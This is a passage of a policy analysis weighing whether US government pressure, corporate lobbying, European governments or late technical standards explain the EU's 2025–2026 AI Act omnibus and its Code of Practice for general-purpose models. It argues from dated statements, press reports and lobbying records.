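But the fixed dates may have mattered more to CCIA's members than the rest combined. In December, CCIA (2025) called the delay of up to 16 months "crucial". CCIA got that delay when negotiators agreed on it in May, although CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (2026) called it "the bare minimum" and criticised them for keeping registration and refusing more time for labelling.

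### Why the frontier duties were left alone

The omnibus did not give American companies the targeted relief that would be expected if US government pressure had been its main cause. American companies that sell high-risk software benefit from the delay, but so do European banks, employers and manufacturers, and the duties specific to frontier developers stayed in force. This is evidence that American pressure was not the main cause.

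This is not very strong evidence, though. The frontier duties had already started in August 2025, and it is easier to postpone a rule than to suspend one companies are already following. The lighter Code and the promise of a lenient first year had also given American developers less to complain about. If the backfire hypothesis is right, Washington's attacks may have made the frontier duties politically harder to change.

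American companies could also have got what they wanted through data protection law. On the same day, the Commission proposed changes to that law in a separate omnibus, and CCIA Europe welcomed the attempt to clarify how it applies to AI. Access to personal data for training may matter more to a frontier developer than a change to the AI Act.

Suppose, for illustration, that the omnibus had a 30% chance of leaving the frontier duties alone if Washington was its main cause, and a 70% chance if European politics was. Someone who initially considered the two causes equally likely should, after learning that the duties were left alone, lower the probability of the American account from 50% to 30%. But if the softer Code had already satisfied Washington, the 30% chance might instead be 60%, and the probability of the American account would fall only to 46%.

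### Machinery

European industry gained the most from a change the Commission had not proposed. Some machines use AI for safety, for example to stop a press when someone's hand is too close. Without the change, their makers would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, the EU's 2023 law on machine safety. The Commission had recognised this overlap in November 2025 but promised only guidelines.

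The Parliament and the Council went much further and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices. For products in Section B, the EU instead builds similar requirements into the law on each type of product. Machinery was the only product group that the omnibus moved.

The exemption was partial, because the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management and human oversight. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and offer a consistent level of protection. Machine makers will therefore have one main law to follow instead of two. Whether they also face weaker safety duties depends on what the Commission writes.

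The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only improves a product's performance or convenience no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger someone. Makers of other products benefit from this too.

Demands for this kind of relief came from industrial companies. In a statement of 23 February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE, which represents machine makers and many other businesses, named machinery manufacturers first among the industries it was trying to help through the omnibus (DigitalEurope, 2026). The business group ERT, in its *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, asked the Parliament and the Council to remove unnecessary burdens from "Europe's industrial base and digital companies". CCIA's eight recommendations do not include moving machinery out of the Act.

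It is less clear which governments wanted the change. The Council could not have adopted it without broad support, but the law does not record who asked for it. Makers of medical devices, another group that DigitalEurope said it was helping, did not get the same treatment. Instead, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law offers equivalent protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements can no longer apply. Governments of countries with large machine-building industries may have pushed harder for machinery, but the legal texts do not show whether they did.

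Lobbying by European companies explains the treatment of machinery better than the other explanations do. A threat from Washington would hardly explain why legislators chose this one product group, even though some American companies sell machines in Europe. A drafting compromise is more plausible, because the two laws did overlap. But the Commission knew about the overlap and thought guidelines were enough, so something else persuaded legislators to change the law.

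The Parliament and the Council also restored registration and shortened the grace period for labelling, both against CCIA's wishes, while adding relief for machinery. This suggests that industrial companies had more success with the legislators than technology companies did. It was not simply a choice of European firms over American ones, because some European software companies also lost out.

### The January 2026 text-matching analysis

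*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, is the best-known case for American corporate influence on the omnibus. The groups quoted the Commission's proposed changes next to requests from technology companies and their associations. Most of the changes concerned data protection, but three concerned the AI Act: ending registration for systems that providers consider not high-risk, delaying the high-risk rules, and allowing wider use of sensitive data.

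Some of the Commission's proposals closely matched industry requests. Dot Europe, an association with large American members, had asked for almost exactly the change to registration that the Commission proposed. Google had asked for the permission to use sensitive data to counter bias to cover all AI systems and general-purpose models, and the Commission proposed that too. The AI Act quotations come from responses to the Commission's call for evidence, which closed on 14 October 2025, about five weeks before the Commission published the proposal.

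Other requests match the changes less closely. DigitalEurope had wanted to abolish all mandatory registration and the related databases. CCIA and DigitalEurope had asked for at least twelve months between the arrival of standards and the start of the high-risk rules, but the Commission proposed six for stand-alone systems. Meta had wanted to pause the Act's implementation and enforcement, but the duties for general-purpose models continued as planned.

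The method's main weakness is that it starts from changes the Commission made and looks for companies that had asked for them, so it leaves out requests that failed, such as a higher compute threshold. A company that makes enough requests will probably see a few of them in the final proposal even if it had no influence.

The comparison also depends on which companies it includes. For the AI Act, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quoted six organisations, but the Commission received 513 responses to its call for evidence. If many European companies also asked for the delay, the fact that American companies asked for it is poor evidence that they caused it. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) said that the proposal contained many of the changes the forum had called for, so someone could use the same method to argue that European AI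 companies had shaped the omnibus.

The paper looks beyond technology companies in at least one case. It attributes a proposed change to the data protection rules on automated decisions mainly to insurers, although technology companies would also benefit. This is a strength, but it also shows how much the result depends on which industries are included. The paper does not compare the AI Act changes with the requests of machinery makers or European start-ups.

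It is also disputed whom the associations represent. When the Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit organisation, invited DigitalEurope to respond, it said it was wrong to describe it as representing only or primarily "Big Tech". DigitalEurope's members are 43 national associations and 120 companies. It says that each member has one vote and that all the companies pay the same fee. It also said its work on the omnibus was mainly about problems shared by many European industries, including health technology and energy.

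The reply is a fair objection to treating every DigitalEurope request as an American one. But large companies can have more influence than other members with the same vote, because they can assign more staff to drafting an association's positions. DigitalEurope also had an interest in distancing itself from the label, and it did not deny making the requests that the campaigners quoted. Its papers are evidence that a broad group of companies wanted the changes, but they provide little evidence of which members wanted them most.

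The analysis also attributes the delay to a campaign by technology companies and the Trump administration. Comparing the changes with what each side requested cannot show whether a government's threats mattered, because the Commission could have proposed the same delay whether it was frightened or persuaded.

The final law weakens the campaigners' case. The Parliament and the Council rejected the proposed change to registration and narrowed the proposed change on sensitive data. Of the three proposals that matched technology companies' requests, only the delay became law unchanged, and European industry had wanted it too. The campaigners' analysis is therefore moderate evidence that technology companies influenced the Commission's proposal, but weak evidence that they determined the final law.

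### Late technical standards

The European Commission gave more practical reasons for the delay, saying that technical standards were late and that some governments had not yet chosen the authorities and testing bodies that the system needed. The high-risk rules are general, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into detailed specifications, called harmonised standards. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the rules they cover. Without them, it has to work out for itself what counts as, say, adequate accuracy or human oversight, and may get it wrong.

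This is a form of the drafting explanation, because it attributes the delay to an unfinished technical system that would have needed more time even without lobbying. The basic facts are not seriously disputed. CCIA said in May 2026 that the necessary standards were still missing, and Cooley gives their lateness as the main reason for the longest delay.

The design of the proposal supports the Commission's account. The Commission proposed that the rules start soon after standards or other support became available. Companies preferred a fixed delay, which the Commission could have proposed if it had only wanted to please them. CCIA objected that the Commission's approach made the date unpredictable. The Parliament and the Council then chose fixed dates, so the rules will wait until December 2027 even if the standards arrive much earlier. The late standards therefore explain the Commission's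 proposal better than they explain the final law.

The missing standards also explain only part of the omnibus, since they were no reason to abolish registration, widen the use of sensitive data or move machinery to another list. Those changes fit the competitiveness agenda better. The Commission justified its own changes mostly as ways to cut costs, and expected the whole proposal to save about €300–430 million.

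The Commission published no impact assessment, which would normally compare options. It argued that the amendments were technical and that there were no options it could meaningfully compare. This argument is hard to accept for the delay, because the Commission could have compared a shorter postponement with a longer one, or with starting the rules on time and enforcing them gently.

When the Code for frontier AI was late, the Commission promised leniency. A few months later, when the standards for high-risk systems were late, it moved the date instead. Practical differences may explain why. The standards were much further behind than the Code had been, and the high-risk rules apply to far more companies, many of which have no specialists in AI law. The high-risk rules also involve national authorities, and the Commission could not promise that those authorities would be lenient.

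But the high-risk rules also worried many more European companies. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argued that the EU had mainly gained time without fixing the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems. Late standards probably made some delay likely regardless of who was lobbying. But they do not explain why the Commission refused to move the legal deadlines in July 2025 and then proposed moving some of them in November, unless the outlook for the standards worsened sharply in those four months.

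## What American and European officials said and did

EU officials gain by denying that Washington influenced them, while US officials and campaigners gain by saying that it did. A statement from any of them is therefore better evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest.

Most American complaints about European technology regulation concerned two laws other than the AI Act. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large online platforms to deal with illegal and harmful content, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how the largest technology companies treat their competitors. A threat over either law is at best indirect evidence of American pressure on the AI Act.

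### The letter from the US Mission

The clearest American demand about AI rules was a letter from the US Mission to the EU. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) first reported it on 25 April 2025, in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. They said the Mission had written to the Commission and several European governments, objecting to adoption of the Code in its current form. The letter may have been sent slightly earlier, because Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* says the Mission had contacted the Commission "in the last few weeks". Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the letter had arrived.

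Accounts differ on what the Mission asked for. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that the Mission wanted the EU to halt implementation of the whole AI Act unless it dealt with the American objections. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* described a demand to withdraw the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*, gives the most detailed account, because MLex had seen the commentary that set out the American position. In this démarche, a formal diplomatic request, the US government asked the Commission to pause the Act "or at least" to fix the Code. It wanted the Code to be more flexible, less prescriptive and more closely aligned with the Act, with stronger protection of trade secrets and a clearer relationship with EU copyright law. According to PYMNTS, the US government also offered help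 from its technical experts.

The US Mission failed to get its first choice, but the final Code was shorter and less prescriptive, which is roughly what the Mission had requested as a fallback.

But American companies had been asking for the same things for months. Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, wrote that the letter echoed many of their concerns, including the complaint that parts of the Code had no basis in the Act. The Mission also adopted the Commission's new emphasis on innovation, saying that the Code had to "better enable AI innovation". The letter therefore seems to have added diplomatic weight to the companies' case, but few new arguments. If the letter had any effect, the companies were partly responsible, because they had made the case first.

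Writing to national governments made sense, since they would help assess the finished Code and vote on any change to the Act. In June, several governments called for a delay. It is unclear whether they were among the letter's recipients, because the press reports do not name them.

An EU official told Euronews in May 2025 that American companies were "very proactive" in the drafting and that the change of administration had not made them pull back. This is weak evidence, because EU officials have an interest in saying that the process is going well, but it suggests that the companies were still bargaining over the text and were not relying on Washington to block it.

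### Signatures and diplomacy

The US government may also have affected the Code without asking for particular changes. The Code was voluntary and would have looked like a failure if the leading American developers had refused to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some people in the EU had made those signatures the measure of success, partly "to calm transatlantic woes". Companies could then threaten not to sign to get a weaker text. Haeck wrote in May that the Commission needed a Code acceptable to both the large technology companies and the Trump administration.

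Trade tension could plausibly have increased the companies' bargaining power in this way. But the Commission would have wanted the signatures anyway, because a voluntary code is of little use if the main developers ignore it. Nemitz and Oueslati were also campaigning against a weaker Code. An internal Commission paper linking the signatures to relations with Washington would be much better evidence than their assessment.

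On 30 July 2025, 20 days after the Code came out, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, complained that the EU was forcing American companies to sign it to get access to the European market (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*). A former EU policymaker strongly disagreed. "Forced" is an exaggeration, since Meta had refused to sign and could still sell in Europe, although companies that don't sign can expect closer scrutiny.

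The remark is more useful as evidence of how Washington saw the result. If Kratsios had believed that the administration had forced the EU to rewrite the Code, he would have had good reason to boast about it three days after a trade deal with the EU. Instead, he presented the outcome as a defeat for American companies. This is some evidence against Washington having secured a private bargain over the Code. It doesn't show that the letter had no effect, because Kratsios could have won some changes and still complained in the hope of getting more.

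### Tariff threats and the August 2025 trade statement

The administration's trade threats were mostly about laws other than the EU's AI rules. In February 2025 a White House memorandum ordered a review of foreign digital taxes and regulation. Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) notes that the accompanying fact sheet named the DMA and the DSA. By early summer, the Commission was denying that either law was part of the tariff talks, according to Agence Europe's *Under pressure from US, European Commission continues to deny any relaxation*.

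The US and the EU announced a trade framework in July and published its terms on 21 August. The Trump administration's *Joint Statement Between the United States and the European Union* (2025) has 19 points and does not mention the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA. Its only reference to AI is an EU plan to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Point 17 commits both sides to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", but its specific promises concern fees for using telecoms networks and customs duties on electronic transmissions. American negotiators could argue that the AI Act is an unjustified barrier, because the statement does not define the term.

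The omission is informative because the same document names other EU laws that the EU promised to change or apply more flexibly, including the law against products linked to deforestation, the carbon border levy and two directives on companies' sustainability duties. For one of those directives, the EU even promised to propose changes to the rules on civil liability. It could have listed a promise to soften the AI Act in the same way. It may have preferred to keep such a promise private, since conceding on digital rules would have been more embarrassing than conceding on sustainability reporting, which the Commission was already cutting. But nothing in the published terms supports the idea that the EU traded AI rules for lower tariffs.

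Four days later Trump threatened additional tariffs on all countries with digital taxes, laws or regulations that he considered discriminatory. The threat was broad enough to cover the AI Act. According to Deccan Herald's *EU rejects Trump's claim of unfair digital rules targeting US tech*, the Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate and defended the DSA and the DMA in particular.

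The most explicit offer came on 24 November 2025, five days after the Commission proposed the AI omnibus. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was in Brussels to discuss the 50% American tariff on European steel and aluminium. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025), he said the US was talking to the EU about rolling back the EU's technology rules and would offer "a cool steel and aluminum deal" in exchange. *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, from the American think tank CEPA, identifies the DSA and the DMA as the rules he wanted the EU to scale back.

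Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, met Lutnick and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer that day. Mexico Business News' *US-EU Trade Talks Link Steel Tariffs to EU Tech Rules* reports that she briefed them on the new plan to ease the AI and data protection rules. The Commission evidently thought Washington would like the plan. But the proposal was already public, and presenting it to US officials doesn't show that the Commission proposed it for their sake.

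Washington does not appear to have given anything in return for the omnibus. Lutnick asked for changes to other laws, and American officials were still refusing to lower the steel tariffs three weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025). This is fairly good evidence against a deal, but weaker evidence against a concession made in advance, because the Commission could have softened the AI rules in the hope of goodwill that never came.

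### American pressure in 2026

While the Parliament and the Council were negotiating the omnibus, the US government kept up the pressure, again mainly over other digital rules.

- **December 2025.** The US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European services. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* says it named several companies that had benefited from access to the American market, including SAP, DHL and the AI developer Mistral.
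- **March 2026.** Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, asked to reopen talks on non-tariff barriers. Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* takes this to mean the DMA and the DSA.
- **April 2026.** The Commission confirmed that it was discussing a formal dialogue with Washington on digital technologies and markets, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue*.
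- **June 2026.** Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services, as Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports.
- **July 2026.** The EU fined Google €890 million under the DMA. The next day Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries that treat American business unfairly. Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, quote his prediction that the EU's penalties would be "entirely reversed".

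American lawmakers had asked for such an investigation three days before Trump's announcement. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes their targets as the DMA and the DSA. On 2 August, the Commission was about to gain the power to fine frontier developers, so this would have been a good moment for the lawmakers to object to the AI Act too.

Greer's account of the talks casts doubt on Lutnick's. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, quotes Greer as saying in April 2026 that the US was having discussions with the Commission on the DMA "really for the first time ever". A trade negotiator gains nothing by admitting that earlier efforts had not even led to a discussion. If Greer was right, Lutnick overstated the talks' progress when he described them in November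 2025, at least on the DMA, and the Commission's denials that summer were more truthful than they might have seemed.

European campaigners saw the planned dialogue as a danger to the AI Act as well. *Europe's digital laws are not bargaining chips* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned that the dialogue could become a "backdoor" for weakening the whole digital rulebook. That may happen, but the dialogue could not have caused the omnibus, because the Commission had proposed it more than four months earlier.

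Washington also pressured individuals. CEPA reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to lobby against the EU's digital rules, and that the administration considered sanctions against European officials who had helped draft them. In April 2026, American campaign groups wrote in a letter published by the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) that the administration had barred people working on technology regulation from entering the country. They concluded that the administration and the industry had "effectively hindered EU regulation efforts". Officials might well become more cautious if they risked being barred from the United States. But the groups were trying to mobilise resistance to that pressure, and their conclusion was about digital regulation in general.

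Supporters of American pressure drew the opposite conclusion. The think tank ITIF complained in *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) that the message to Brussels had not got through. ITIF wanted tougher measures, so it had a reason to call the earlier ones a failure, and the campaigners likewise had a reason to call them effective.

### What European governments asked for

Several European governments also wanted softer or later AI rules, and Sweden's had said so before the US Mission's letter became public. On 20 February 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, warned that Europe would become "some kind of a museum" if it didn't loosen its AI rules and deregulate, according to Newsio's *Europe risks becoming a ‘museum’ if it doesn’t innovate in AI* (2025). Vance's speech in Paris nine days earlier could have encouraged him, but his argument was that Europe's economy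 had grown much more slowly than those of the United States and China for 20 years.

The campaign for a delay became formal in June, when Poland, which then chaired the Council, circulated a note proposing to "stop the clock" on parts of the AI Act and other digital laws for which technical standards were missing. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table*, points out that the EU had already used this method for its sustainability laws, so Poland was following a European precedent.

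Ministers discussed a pause to the AI Act in Luxembourg on 6 June. heise online's *AI Regulation* reports that the Czech deputy minister, Jan Kavalírek, wanted to postpone by two years the parts of the Act that had not yet taken effect. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was open to later deadlines because the standards were late. Denmark's minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, called for a general moratorium on new digital rules. Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* reports that Spain's minister, Óscar López, described the task as "synchronizing our clocks" and supported simplification but not deregulation.

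Helzer and Torres (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, announced their strong support for the Polish proposal on the day of the meeting. They could now back a European government's plan, which was probably more useful to them than an American demand.

Most of these governments were thinking about the high-risk rules, but Poland went further. In an interview for *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* (Bertuzzi, 2025), its deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said that pausing the duties for general-purpose models should be an option if the Code was not ready in time. Those duties would start before the EU could pass an amendment, so he suggested an informal understanding that the Commission would not take governments to court over them. But he opposed an unconditional pause, and his condition for pausing the model rules no longer held once the Code came out on 10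 July. Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission's internal discussions had covered only the high-risk rules.

The Commission was already concentrating on the high-risk rules by 11 June, well before the omnibus, and the missing standards gave governments a specific reason to postpone them. The US Mission had concentrated on the Code. The later delay to the high-risk rules was therefore closer to what European governments had emphasised than to what Washington had, which may help explain why the EU treated the two sets of rules differently.

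Kristersson became the first head of government to ask for a pause in the AI Act. His office confirmed on 25 June that he would raise it with the other EU leaders that week, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He called the rules "confusing" because they were taking effect without common standards. In July he asked von der Leyen for a grace period, in a letter that MLex published in *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025).

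EU governments still disagreed in the autumn about whether to pause implementation of the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. Denmark, which had taken over the chair of the Council, asked the other governments on 23 September whether the late standards justified a pause. Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* lists Denmark and Czechia among those in favour.

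France and Germany publicly backed a one-year delay of the high-risk rules on 18 November, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. These statements cannot have caused the Commission's proposal, which was published the next day and which newspapers had described in draft on 7 November. But the two governments could have made their views known earlier, since Commission officials were discussing the draft informally with national capitals. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, was worried about American competition rather than American retaliation. She said that the Act's uncertainties were slowing innovation while the United States and China led the AI race (Armangau and Genovese, 2025, *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*).

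France and Germany are unlikely to have cited competition as cover for giving in to Washington, because on the same day they asked for measures that could hurt American companies. heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* describes a joint paper in which they called for the DMA to cover cloud computing, complained of "predatory practices" by some cloud and AI companies, and asked the Commission to examine AI under the DMA. American companies dominate the cloud market, and Washington was already attacking the DMA. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz did raise the risk of American retaliation, but over a possible levy on digital platforms, not the AI Act.

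German Chancellor Merz also supported lighter rules for industrial AI in spring 2026. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that the omnibus talks broke down because the Parliament wanted to move several kinds of products out of the Act's direct scope and the Council resisted. The Parliament therefore seems to have pushed hardest for the change that machine makers eventually got, with Merz's support but at first without that of the Council as a whole.

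### The "engaging" remark and the Commission's reply

The most important European statement suggesting that American pressure had an influence is a senior EU official's remark, reported on 7 November 2025, that Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington on the AI Act. EU officials normally avoid saying such things.

The remark is still hard to interpret. The official was anonymous, so we can't tell whether the remark was awkward for them to make. An official who opposed the omnibus could have wanted to discredit it, and one involved in the trade talks could have wanted to show Washington that the EU was being helpful. "Engaging" could mean negotiating over particular provisions or giving a briefing like the one Virkkunen gave Lutnick and Greer 17 days later.

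Regnier gave the Commission's public explanation the same day. Bloomberg's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025) quotes him saying that the Commission was "hearing concerns from the industry and from our member states". Asked about American pressure, he said that the EU listened to concerns but that it was not for a third country to decide on its laws. He separately told Nolan (*EU considers weakening landmark AI Act*, 2025) that the Commission was still considering options for a delay.

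A spokesperson would have said this whether or not Washington had influenced the proposal, so the denial is weak evidence. Regnier also denied only that foreign governments make EU law, not that the Commission considers what they want. His claim about member states is better evidence because it can be checked against public records. Sweden, Poland, Czechia, Denmark and Germany had called for a delay or expressed openness to one months before he spoke. His reference to industry is less helpful because he did not say whether he meant European or American companies.

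Both statements could be true. The Commission could have been responding mainly to European governments while keeping Washington informed or hoping that the result would ease the trade dispute.

### Accounts from insiders

In June 2025, Kai Zenner, chief of staff to the German lawmaker Axel Voss, told Andrews that Commission officials were contradicting each other in conversations with journalists and the Parliament. He concluded from such mixed messages that the Commission was "heavily divided", with camps "fighting against each other". Zenner worked for the Parliament rather than the Commission, but he dealt with these officials and had little obvious reason to invent the split.

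If he was right, the Commission had no single position. Officials who already favoured a delay could use American threats, letters from companies or requests from ministers as arguments against their colleagues. A little outside pressure could then have had a large effect, and officials on different sides could have honestly given different reasons for the same decision.

Zenner also said that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations over the Act that its deadlines were too short for regulators and companies. This supports the view that the delay resulted partly from how the EU had drafted the law. But the claim reflects well on Voss, his employer, so it would be more convincing from someone who had defended the deadlines.

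Laura Caroli, a former adviser to Brando Benifei in the Parliament, disagreed that developers needed more time. In *EU Rules for General-Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, published hours before the final Code, she urged the Commission to resist "delay tactics". She had an interest in protecting a law she had worked on, but her argument was about industry's claims, not threats from Washington.

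None of these people wrote the Code. One of its chairs could say whether the AI Office had passed on Washington's objections or asked for changes because of them. Such an admission would be strong evidence of American influence, because it would damage the chair's own reputation for independence.

### Did American attacks make the EU more resistant?

If the backfire hypothesis is right, the EU should have refused Washington more firmly than it refused Europeans who asked for the same thing, and at first sight it did. The Commission would not back down on the Code when the American letter became public in April. Six weeks later, after Poland's proposal, Virkkunen told ministers that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act. Standerski called her openness a welcome shift.

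But Washington wanted changes to the Code or a halt to the whole Act, while Virkkunen offered to consider a delay only if standards and guidelines were late. When Europeans asked for a broad halt, the Commission refused them too. On 4 July 2025, the day after the European chief executives' letter, Regnier said there was "no stop the clock" and ruled out any pause or grace period. He based this on the legal deadlines, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission's firmest refusal of the year was therefore a response to a debate that European companies and governments had started, so it is hard to explain as defiance of Washington.

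The refusal surprised some observers. CEPA's *The Washington Effect*, written that summer, called it most probable that the duties for general-purpose models would be delayed by 12 to 24 months along with the high-risk rules. But the duties for models began on time, as Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, had insisted they would. An amendment could not have passed before August, and the missing standards were a problem only for the high-risk rules. These are simpler explanations for the different treatment than American hostility, though that hostility could have made the Commission more determined to keep the date.

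The timing of the omnibus is also evidence against a strong backfire effect. The Commission proposed the delay less than three months after Trump's August tariff threat, while Washington was still demanding changes to other digital laws. If open threats had made concessions on AI too embarrassing, the Commission would probably have waited until the threats died down.

It is more plausible that American pressure backfired for the laws that Trump attacked most often. Ribera, the competition commissioner, said in August 2025 that the EU could not be "subject to the will of a third country", according to The Irish Times' *Stand up to Trump on Big Tech, says EU antitrust chief* (2025). After Lutnick's offer in November, Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025) quoted her calling the digital rulebook "not up for negotiation". Agence Europe's *MEPs implore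 European Commission to toughen up implementation of Digital Markets Act* describes a draft resolution of April 2026 in which the Parliament objected to foreign pressure over the DMA and defended the EU's sovereignty.

Even on the DMA, European officials did not always act as their speeches suggested. The Parliament Magazine's *Blackmail or realpolitik?* reports that the Commission had paused a fine against a technology company while Trump was threatening tariffs.

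American pressure on AI rules was less public, as Haeck noted, so European politicians had less to gain from resisting it. The Parliament objected to foreign interference with the DMA in the spring and approved the AI omnibus by a large majority in June. Its members apparently didn't see postponing the high-risk rules as giving in to American pressure.

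## What lobbying records show about American and European companies

If American developers weakened the Code by persuading its drafters, they should have had better access to those drafters than their critics had. If European companies were responsible, there should be similar evidence of their lobbying in Brussels or in national ministries. Most of the evidence comes from campaign groups that set out to study American companies, so European companies may look less active than they were.

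### Workshops for model providers

The chairs held separate workshops for companies that train general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory found 15 American companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half of the total. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon. Mistral and the Finnish company SiloAI were also on the list. American companies train most of the leading models, so they would have received many of the invitations under any US president.

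The bigger difference was between model providers and everyone else. About 350 other organisations, including campaigners, academics and representatives of European businesses, could attend only working group meetings and crowded plenaries. They had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves and could respond to other speakers only with emojis. Insiders said the AI Office never gave them the minutes of the provider workshops, despite committing to do so.

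Campaigners got their own workshop only after the March draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said officials at the workshop told them that only minor changes were still possible.

A European machine maker therefore had worse access to the chairs than either Google or Mistral. This makes it less likely that European industrial firms shaped the Code through the drafting process, but it doesn't help distinguish the influence of American developers from that of European ones.

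In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but they had no private sessions with the people writing the text.

The Commission denied any favouritism. In Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that all participants had been able to contribute equally and through "the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. But the Commission had a legitimate reason to hold them, since these companies would have to run the tests that the Code described. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all.

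Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the AI Office's consultants, the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS. All three had ties to American model providers. Wavestone had helped Microsoft introduce its Copilot assistant in French companies. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's paying members included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

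The consultants mostly organised meetings, but insiders said they also reviewed or summarised participants' written comments. A summary can make an objection look stronger or weaker than it was, but the campaigners gave no example of a slanted one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest, although they could be a political problem.

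### The last weeks before publication

Nemitz and Oueslati made a more serious allegation on 30 June 2025, that a small number of leading American companies had been holding bilateral meetings with the Commission and had exclusive access to the latest version of the Code. Nemitz had retired from a senior Commission post that year and may have had good sources, but the article gave no dates or documents.

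Press reports support much of the allegation. *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 10 June that the Commission was holding bilateral talks with leading AI companies to secure their support. The companies were still "in the dark" about the copyright parts, it added, so they had not yet seen the whole text. By 27 June, according to *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the Commission had invited companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to see the final version on 2 July, eight days before the public did.

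That meeting was partly meant to persuade the companies to sign. An internal document described in Kroet's *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign* (2025) listed the "benefits of signing the Code" as a topic. The text could still change afterwards, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see final iteration of EU code of practice* that some last changes were made, with mixed results on copyright. If developers had dictated the final edits, the results would probably have been better for them.

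On 27 June, Google's representatives also asked a member of Virkkunen's cabinet, her personal team of advisers, about possible grace periods. Five days later, Kroet (2025) reported in *Commission mulls offering companies signing AI Code compliance grace period* that the Commission was considering one for companies that signed the code. The Commission then promised to be lenient in the first year.

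This is one of the few cases with a dated meeting, a specific request and a matching decision soon afterwards. But Meta, Mistral, the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML and several governments also wanted a delay, according to Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025). The Code was already two months late, so the Commission had a reason to be lenient even without the meeting.

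Critics lobbied at the same time, but mostly in public. *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, published by CAIDP, a non-profit that took part in drafting the code, describes a letter sent to von der Leyen on 25 June. The signatories, including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, asked for mandatory third-party testing and 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed "the direct engagement by the AI Office with industry" in comments to Reuters that the Business and Human Rights Centre republished. His remark supports the claim that Microsoft had good access, since he had no reason to exaggerate it.

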